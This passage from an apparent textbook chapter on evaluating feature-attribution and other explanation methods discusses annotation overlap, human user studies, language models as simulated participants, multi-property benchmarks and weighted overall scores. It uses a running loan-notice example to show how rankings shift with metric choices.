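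Annotators don't fully agree on which evidence to mark. In the six *ERASER* datasets for which DeYoung's group report agreement, the average F1 between individual annotators and the reference marking ranged from 0.62 to 0.87. Annotators also often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify the answer, so an explanation can lose points for naming other good evidence. DeYoung's group collected fuller markings for some of the data to reduce this problem.

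More careful marking can't help when the model relies on the wrong evidence. An example is the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a photograph is divided into 100 squares, the dog might fill 30, snow another 30, and trees the remaining 40.

| Heatmap | Squares marked | Overlap with the dog | Pointing game | Expected effect of removing the marked squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
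| Faithful | 30 of snow | 0 | Miss | Large |
| Unfaithful | 25 of dog, 5 of trees | 0.71 | Hit | Small |

The overlap score is higher for the heatmap that hides the classifier's fault. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat agreement with people as evidence only that an explanation is plausible. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists treating human annotations as the true explanation among the field's reasoning errors, and *AttributionLab* (2023) attributes the mistake to confirmation bias.

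An attribution can also be correct when it highlights unexpected evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) objects to an earlier comparison of a cancer model's attributions with scientific knowledge, because a model can perform well using other signals.

Low overlap is still worth investigating. If a deletion test supports the heatmap, low overlap suggests that the classifier uses evidence people would not. After testing the explanation method separately, the bank could also use overlap to find faults in its model.

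### Automatic scores and human performance

An overlap score might still predict whether a heatmap helps people, even if it can't measure faithfulness. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay participants. Each saw 30 photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. About half judged labels for ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged dog-breed labels. Some also saw a heatmap or three similar training images.

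The researchers then compared three overlap scores with human accuracy on 150 correctly classified photographs from each set. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet. They were between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on dogs and for a second heatmap method on both sets. Some photographs had as few as two viewers for a given heatmap, so chance differences in accuracy probably lowered the correlations. People could also often recognise a correct label without the heatmap. The true relationship may therefore be somewhat stronger, but these results don't validate overlap as a proxy for how well a heatmap helps people check labels.

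One control suggests why overlap might predict so little. Some participants saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. Across all the ImageNet images in the study, including ones altered to fool the classifier, these participants were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who saw GradCAM heatmaps and 72.4% for those who saw no heatmap. Participants who saw the similar training images did best, at 76.1%, but an overlap score can't evaluate that kind of explanation.

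Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, gave people and a network the same masked photographs of happy and angry faces. The masks first revealed the 5% of pixels that an explanation method ranked highest, then gradually more, up to 60%. The 62 participants recognised the expressions best with guided backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and then plain gradients. The network's accuracy on the masked faces gave no consistent ranking of the three methods.

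The paper's full title says that measures with and without people "are not correlated", but the paper reports rankings rather than a correlation coefficient. The study used only ten faces, and each participant saw every face with all three methods. The task also measures how well people recognise a face from part of it, rather than how well they understand the network. Guided backpropagation tends to preserve outlines even when a network's parameters are random, so it could do well here without being faithful to the network.

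In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) instead tested whether people learned to predict a classifier. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, with roughly 30 per condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations. Utility is participants' average accuracy divided by that of people who never saw explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. Asterisks mark clear improvements.

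| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (hides one patch at a time) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

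The deletion test was a poor predictor of how useful a method was. On the two tasks where explanations helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Colin's group suggest the relationship may even be inverse, but six methods per task are too few to establish that.

They also estimated each heatmap's complexity from how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the husky and wolf images, but the result for the leaf images was inconclusive. This gives limited support for a complexity score on one task. The support doesn't extend to entropy, which ignores where the highlighted pixels are.

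The visual similarity of the two classes in the highlighted regions predicted how useful the heatmaps were better than deletion scores did. A heatmap can show that a classifier uses a fox's ears, but not whether it uses their shape or colour. Snow and grass look so different that showing which region the classifier uses may be enough. If that is right, the fox heatmaps could have been faithful and still not helped. The poor correlation is therefore a reason not to use deletion scores as a proxy for usefulness, but it doesn't show that they fail to measure faithfulness.

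The human results also differ between tasks, so no single automatic ranking could have matched all of them. Plain gradients came last in the study of faces and joint last among the six methods for huskies, but joint first for leaves.

### Language models as simulated participants

A language model that does a participant's task is a more flexible proxy. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, tasks adapted from five published human studies. They checked whether the models and the people ranked the explanations in the same order, without requiring equal scores.

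Let μ be people's average score with an explanation and ε the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. The order of explanations i and j is certain to survive if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

In one of the human studies, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels and scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. A language model that scored 20 points higher than people with both types would preserve this order. But if it scored 20 points higher with counterfactual explanations and 23 points higher with causal ones, the order would reverse, with causal explanations at 84.4% and counterfactual ones at 83.6%. Simulated participants are therefore safest to use when explanations differ greatly in their effect on people, which is also when a small human study could detect the difference.

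Language models had difficulty reproducing the human ranking of three kinds of explanation in a study where 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data. Twelve of the 14 language models had a positive rank correlation with the human ranking, but a random order of three would also have one half the time. Only five had a 95% interval entirely above zero, and the intervals treat the human ranking as certain. GPT-5 did better on another task, rating how much it would want to watch a film under six kinds of explanation. Its average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's.

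A language model's training data may cover the subject of a study, or even include its results. The formula for blood alcohol is widely published, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with artificial data and unnamed features. This makes recall less likely, but means that the models and the human participants did different tasks. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to supplement user testing, not replace it.

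Other researchers ask language models for opinions instead of testing their performance. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had one model rate five explanation methods while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with human ratings. This supports using the model to predict what people will say about an explanation, though Fleischhauer's group don't treat it as a direct substitute for people. The correlation doesn't show that people would make better decisions with the highly rated explanations. One of the eight qualities the model rates is faithfulness, which reading an explanation can't reveal.

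An earlier paper, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), compared how people and language models judged explanations of how a model classified iris flowers. It found significant differences and concluded that language models were not ready to replace human judges. Newer language models may do better, but they also need to be compared with people.

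*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking language models against human responses in every new application. The study found that when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning, language models' answers differed notably from people's, even for a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Explanations often have such differences in wording, for example when a notice says "income" instead of "recent income".

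*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does such a check by giving its prediction task to both people and language models. Alice's bank could likewise give a few of its notices to both applicants and a language model. If the model ranked the notices as the applicants did, the bank could use it to screen more notices of the same kind, then test the best ones on people.

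## Comparing explanation methods across several properties

Alice's bank has to choose one explanation method for its notices. Testing the candidates on a single property would make the choice easy, but a different method may score best on each of faithfulness, stability and compactness.

Researchers have often avoided the problem by testing very little. Of the 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, about 16 papers, recruited experts in the field of application. Of the roughly 180 papers with quantitative evaluations, most measured one or two of the twelve properties, and 73 measured only one, often plausibility.

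These figures are better than earlier ones. A review of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 found evaluation beyond toy examples in only 21%. The share of papers with only anecdotes also fell during the years that Nauta's group covered, though the share with user studies stayed near 20%. More recently, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) summarised 18 studies that compared explanation methods for images. Those studies typically used one or two metrics for each property.

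### Benchmarks with several properties

OpenXAI, a benchmark from 2022, was an early attempt to improve how explanation methods are compared. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) reports that OpenXAI has 22 metrics and seven explanation methods, and publishes leaderboards for six tabular datasets. Its metrics cover faithfulness, stability and fairness between groups, but none measures complexity.

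Sithakoul's group ran a larger comparison on about 50 tabular datasets and counted how often each method came first. For neural networks, Shapley sampling came first on at least 59% of datasets for four of the six faithfulness metrics. The plain gradient came first most often on stability (52%), and LIME did so on two measures of complexity (73% and 62%). On a dataset of diamond prices, the gradient's sensitivity to small input changes was about half that of any other method, but its faithfulness correlation was also the lowest, at 0.30 compared with 0.88 for Shapley sampling.

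LATEC, the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, covers more methods. It applies 17 to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects recorded as sets of points in space), with three datasets and three networks for each type of data. It measures faithfulness with eleven metrics, stability with six and complexity with three. For each metric, the researchers took each method's median score on every pairing of dataset and network, averaged these medians and ranked the methods by the result. They then averaged each method's ranks within a property. The table shows some of the results for images, where 1 is the best rank and 17 the worst.

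| Method | Average rank for stability | Average rank for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| Gradient | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| GradCAM | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.5 | 14.3 |

Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, was also among the best for faithfulness on images, but it came last on all three complexity metrics. Layer-wise relevance propagation came first on all three, and Klein's group think this is because it attributes the output to very few pixels and leaves out some important ones. Kernel SHAP did badly on both properties in the table, so a method that is weak on one property is not necessarily strong on another.

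The complexity ranks need cautious interpretation because all three metrics ignore where pixels are. A compact patch over a bird's head therefore counts as more complex than a few scattered dots. Klein and colleagues thought the GradCAM maps looked more focused than their ranks suggested. The three metrics agreed almost perfectly, but that doesn't show the ranks are right, because all three share this flaw.

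Klein's group recommend Expected Gradients as a starting point because it consistently ranked near the top for faithfulness and stability. Their point cloud results support this less well, since it ranked in the middle of the 14 methods on both properties. On point clouds, LIME had the best average rank for faithfulness (5.2, just ahead of guided backpropagation at 5.3) but by far the worst for stability (13.2).

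In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (May 2026), Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets, with three types of model for each. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and uses the change in output as the attribution. They grouped the results by model accuracy. The table gives average scores for the largest group, on inputs that all three models classified correctly.

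| Method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 | 0.134 | 0.837 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 | 1.110 | 1.765 |
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 | 0.170 | 0.375 |

Selectivity is the tabular form of pixel flipping. LIME ranked last on the faithfulness estimate and first on max-sensitivity, and on correctly classified inputs it held both ranks in all ten accuracy groups. The sensitivity scores have a fault, though. In three of those groups, LIME's maximum sensitivity was lower than its average sensitivity, which is impossible if both describe the same altered inputs on the same scale.

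LIME's rank also differs between benchmarks. On max-sensitivity, it was 16th of 17 for images in LATEC but first for tabular data here. Sithakoul et al. found its explanations much simpler than Kernel SHAP's and attributed this to the sparse formula that LIME fits. Pereira et al. fitted a formula that tends to keep every feature, and in their most accurate group the two methods had similar complexity scores (4.97 and 5.22, on inputs that every model got wrong). A ranking of LIME therefore applies to the particular settings and data tested.

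### Single overall scores

People choosing a method might prefer a single number, which *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) tried to provide by combining functional tests from earlier papers. In one test, a model outputs 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever and 0 otherwise, and the explanation should give the two symptoms equal importance. In another, a cough adds a further 10 to the output, so the explanation should rank cough above fever. Most of the tests check for such patterns instead of exact values, so the same test can be applied to methods with different scales. *Compare-xAI* excludes any test for which two opposite explanations could both be correct.

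Their preprint had 22 tests in five categories: fidelity, fragility (resistance to deliberate manipulation), stability, simplicity and stress (large or difficult inputs). Each method's "comprehensibility score" was the average of its five category scores. The researchers reasoned that each failed test means extra work for the user, such as running the method several times or checking for manipulation. But they didn't measure anyone's work, so the score only summarizes test results, although its name suggests a finding about people.

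Half of the methods scored between 0.70 and 0.85 overall, while the gap between a method's best and worst category averaged about 72 percentage points. Methods with similar overall scores can therefore have very different weaknesses. Suppose two methods both average 0.80, but one scores 0.2 on fragility, the other scores 0.2 on fidelity, and both do well elsewhere. A bank whose staff have no reason to manipulate the explanations could accept the first method, but the second would give Alice false reasons.

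The version published in July 2023, *Compare-xAI* (2023), is more modest. It reports results for 13 methods on 11 tests in four categories, and its abstract doesn't mention comprehensibility. Dropping the simplicity category is an improvement, because its tests checked for violations of axioms. One checked whether a feature the model doesn't use gets an attribution of zero, which the published version correctly classifies as a test of fidelity.

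A newer overall score lets the user set the weights. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, proposed it in August:

trust = α × robustness + (1 − α) × fidelity

Robustness is 1 minus the average change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. The researchers tried the score on 253 records about food security in Madagascar, with three models and with SHAP and LIME as the explanation methods. They used α = 0.5 but suggested a higher value when explanations are for non-technical staff and a lower one for regulators. Recalculating the score from their results for the original models gives three different winners:

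| Model and method | Robustness | Fidelity | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 0.74 | 0.88 | **0.84** | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | **0.85** | 0.88 |
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.80 | **0.91** |

For the neural network with LIME, for example, the first total is 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.88 = 0.84. Each candidate is a model paired with an explanation method, so the score depends on both choices.

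The fidelity column has a more serious problem. Ralinirina's group say that high fidelity means the output shifts noticeably when the most important features are removed. Their formula is

fidelity = 1 − |change in output| / |original output|

which is high when the output barely shifts. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the output by only 1.6% on average, and the formula turned this into a fidelity of 0.984. If fidelity were the size of the change instead, the boosted trees with SHAP would lead on both properties and win whatever the weights.

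Even that win would be hard to interpret, because the trust score does not show how the model responded to feature removal or whether an explanation contained only zeros. Removing three features from the boosted trees had the same effect as removing 82 of the 83. Ralinirina's group attribute this to an overconfident model, but the model may also depend on very few features, which SHAP and LIME both ranked in the top three. For some inputs, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero.

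When scores are rescaled before averaging, adding a method to the comparison can change which of the others scores highest, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose LIME scores 0.6 for faithfulness and 0.9 for stability, while Baseline Shapley scores 0.9 and 0.5. With equal weights, LIME has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.70. The researcher then adds a third method, with scores of 0.5 and 0, and rescales each property so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Baseline Shapley now has the higher average, 0.78 to 0.63. Averaging rescaled scores is common, according to Klein and colleagues, who used ranks partly to avoid problems of scale. However, ranks treat a tiny difference between adjacent methods the same as a large one.

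### What makes a comparison unfair

A property that is easy to test can crowd out one that isn't. Sithakoul and colleagues counted the metrics in several software libraries:

| Library | Faithfulness | Stability | Complexity | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 12 | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| OpenXAI | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| BEExAI | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| XAI-Bench | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging all nine BEExAI metrics would give faithfulness two-thirds of the total weight, because it has more metrics than the other properties, and would give relevance to the reader no weight. BEExAI avoids this by reporting the metrics separately. It uses one metric for stability, partly because stability takes a lot of computation to measure.

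The same thing can happen within a property. Three of LATEC's six stability metrics are the relative measures that differ mainly in what they divide by, and they rank the methods almost identically for images. Counting them as one metric leaves Expected Gradients in first place but moves guided backpropagation from seventh to second. LATEC also has no parameter-randomisation test, which guided backpropagation is known to fail. Klein and colleagues left out axioms and overlap with marked regions because some axioms don't apply to every method and overlap requires someone to mark the regions. These reasons are sensible, but a reader who sees only the ranking won't know which tests were left out.

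Comparisons across forms of explanation are harder still, because many tests fit only one or two forms. In the studies that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, researchers used incremental deletion mainly for feature attributions and heatmaps. They used measures of how much a counterfactual changes mainly for examples, generated inputs and text. Explanation size was the most widely used measure, applied to ten forms of explanation. A bank that wants to compare an attribution, a counterfactual and a decision tree may end up comparing their lengths. "Raise your credit score by 80 points" has one item and Alice's attribution has four, but they tell her different things, and the count doesn't show which she needs.

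The bank could instead test all three with the same task, such as predicting the model's decisions on ten changed applications. This is fairer, although it favours explanations that cover many cases over a counterfactual that describes one change precisely.

A single benchmark may not run the same tests on every method. In the Compare-xAI preprint, Belaid and colleagues report that a method was eligible for 12.3 tests on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The number depends on which models the method can explain, so a method that works on more kinds of model is eligible for more tests and has more chances to fail.

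A test can also share its assumptions with a method. Feature ablation sets each attribution to the drop in output when that feature is replaced with a baseline value, and the faithfulness estimate correlates attributions with drops measured in the same way. If both use the same baseline, the correlation is 1 by construction. For Alice, ablation would return the results of the single swaps, so a single-swap test would compare those results with themselves.

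Pereira and colleagues recognise that this overlap probably explains the near-perfect scores for ablation. Ablation's lead almost disappears on selectivity, which is measured by removing features cumulatively. The shared assumption matters most when features interact. When two bad factors are present and either alone would trigger the same penalty, ablation attributes none of the penalty to either, and the single-feature test scores this as correct. Ra-NEM has a similar advantage on deletion and insertion scores.

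### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful because they compare methods on the same models and inputs, which separate papers rarely do. Klein's group found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and networks within one type of data, but not between types, so a bank should not choose a method based on results from photographs. Their benchmark also drew attention to Expected Gradients, which none of the 18 earlier studies had tested. Because they published all 326,790 saliency maps and 378,000 scores, other researchers can regroup the metrics or drop a doubtful one.

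The argument against overall rankings is that faithfulness, stability and complexity have no common unit. Klein and colleagues found no method that ranked high on every property and type of data. Belaid and colleagues described a ranking without weights, in which method A would rank above method B only if it scored at least as well on every test, ran at least as fast, explained every model that B can explain and offered every form of output that B offers. They considered this impossible to apply with many tests, so they used averages instead.

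The bank can still use a weaker version of their rule. It can discard any method that another beats on every property the bank cares about, then choose among the rest based on what its notices are for. This won't always leave one method, but it doesn't require the bank to decide how much faithfulness a given change in length is worth.

### Comparing for a purpose

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It produces no ranking. Researchers using it state which output they are explaining, what counts as a feature, which baseline they used and how the method treats missing features. They also report the method's axioms, its sampling error, a randomisation check, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known ways the method could fail in their setting.

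One example is a credit-risk model with 14 features. The report gives the output (the probability of default), the baseline (1,000 past applicants) and an infidelity of 0.012. It also includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the method may understate their joint effect. A lender could use this information, but not a leaderboard position, to judge whether the attributions suit its notices.

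The checklist also helps when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to confirm that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then compare their baselines and treatment of missing features, and finally measure the approximation error in each. They count a disagreement as substantive only if a difference remains after these steps. The checklist is a proposal, and it covers only local attributions. None of its ten items covers who will read the explanation, so Alice's lender could complete them all and still send her a notice she can't use.

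In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul base their comparison on the reader's legal position. They score ten methods, including attributions, rules and counterfactuals, against three sets of duties in the European Union's AI Act. Article 86 covers explanations to people affected by a decision, in uses such as credit scoring. Articles 13 and 14 cover instructions for the organisations that use a system, and Article 11 covers technical documentation.

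The researchers decided which properties each set of duties requires. Article 86 calls for short explanations of individual decisions, while Article 11 calls for detailed documentation of the whole model. They excluded methods of the wrong kind, such as LIME and counterfactuals for Article 11. They then rated each remaining method from 1 to 5 on each property, divided the ratings by 5, and averaged them within and across properties.

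The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than test results. ChatGPT drafted them from the researchers' guidelines, and the researchers revised every score after reviewing the literature. Using judgement allowed them to compare different forms of explanation, but the ratings can describe an ideal version of a method. For example, SHAP received the top score for naming only features that influence the output, although some versions assign importance to features the model does not use. Sovrano and colleagues say that the totals do not prove legal compliance.

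SHAP came first for all three sets of duties. To check this, the researchers raised and lowered the weights of individual requirements by up to 0.2, and the rankings within each property stayed the same. But they always gave faithfulness, robustness and complexity equal weight. For Article 86, complexity means how short the explanation is. If it counts twice, the order at the top reverses:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Shortness | Equal weights | Shortness counted twice |
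|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.80** | 0.75 |
| Anchors (short rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 | **0.76** |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Counting shortness twice gives SHAP a total of (1.00 + 0.80 + 2 × 0.60) / 4 = 0.75, and Anchors narrowly overtakes it despite a robustness score of 0.33. If Alice's bank were in the EU, it could justify either choice from the same ratings. It would have to decide how much faithfulness and robustness to give up for a shorter notice, which it couldn't determine from the ratings.
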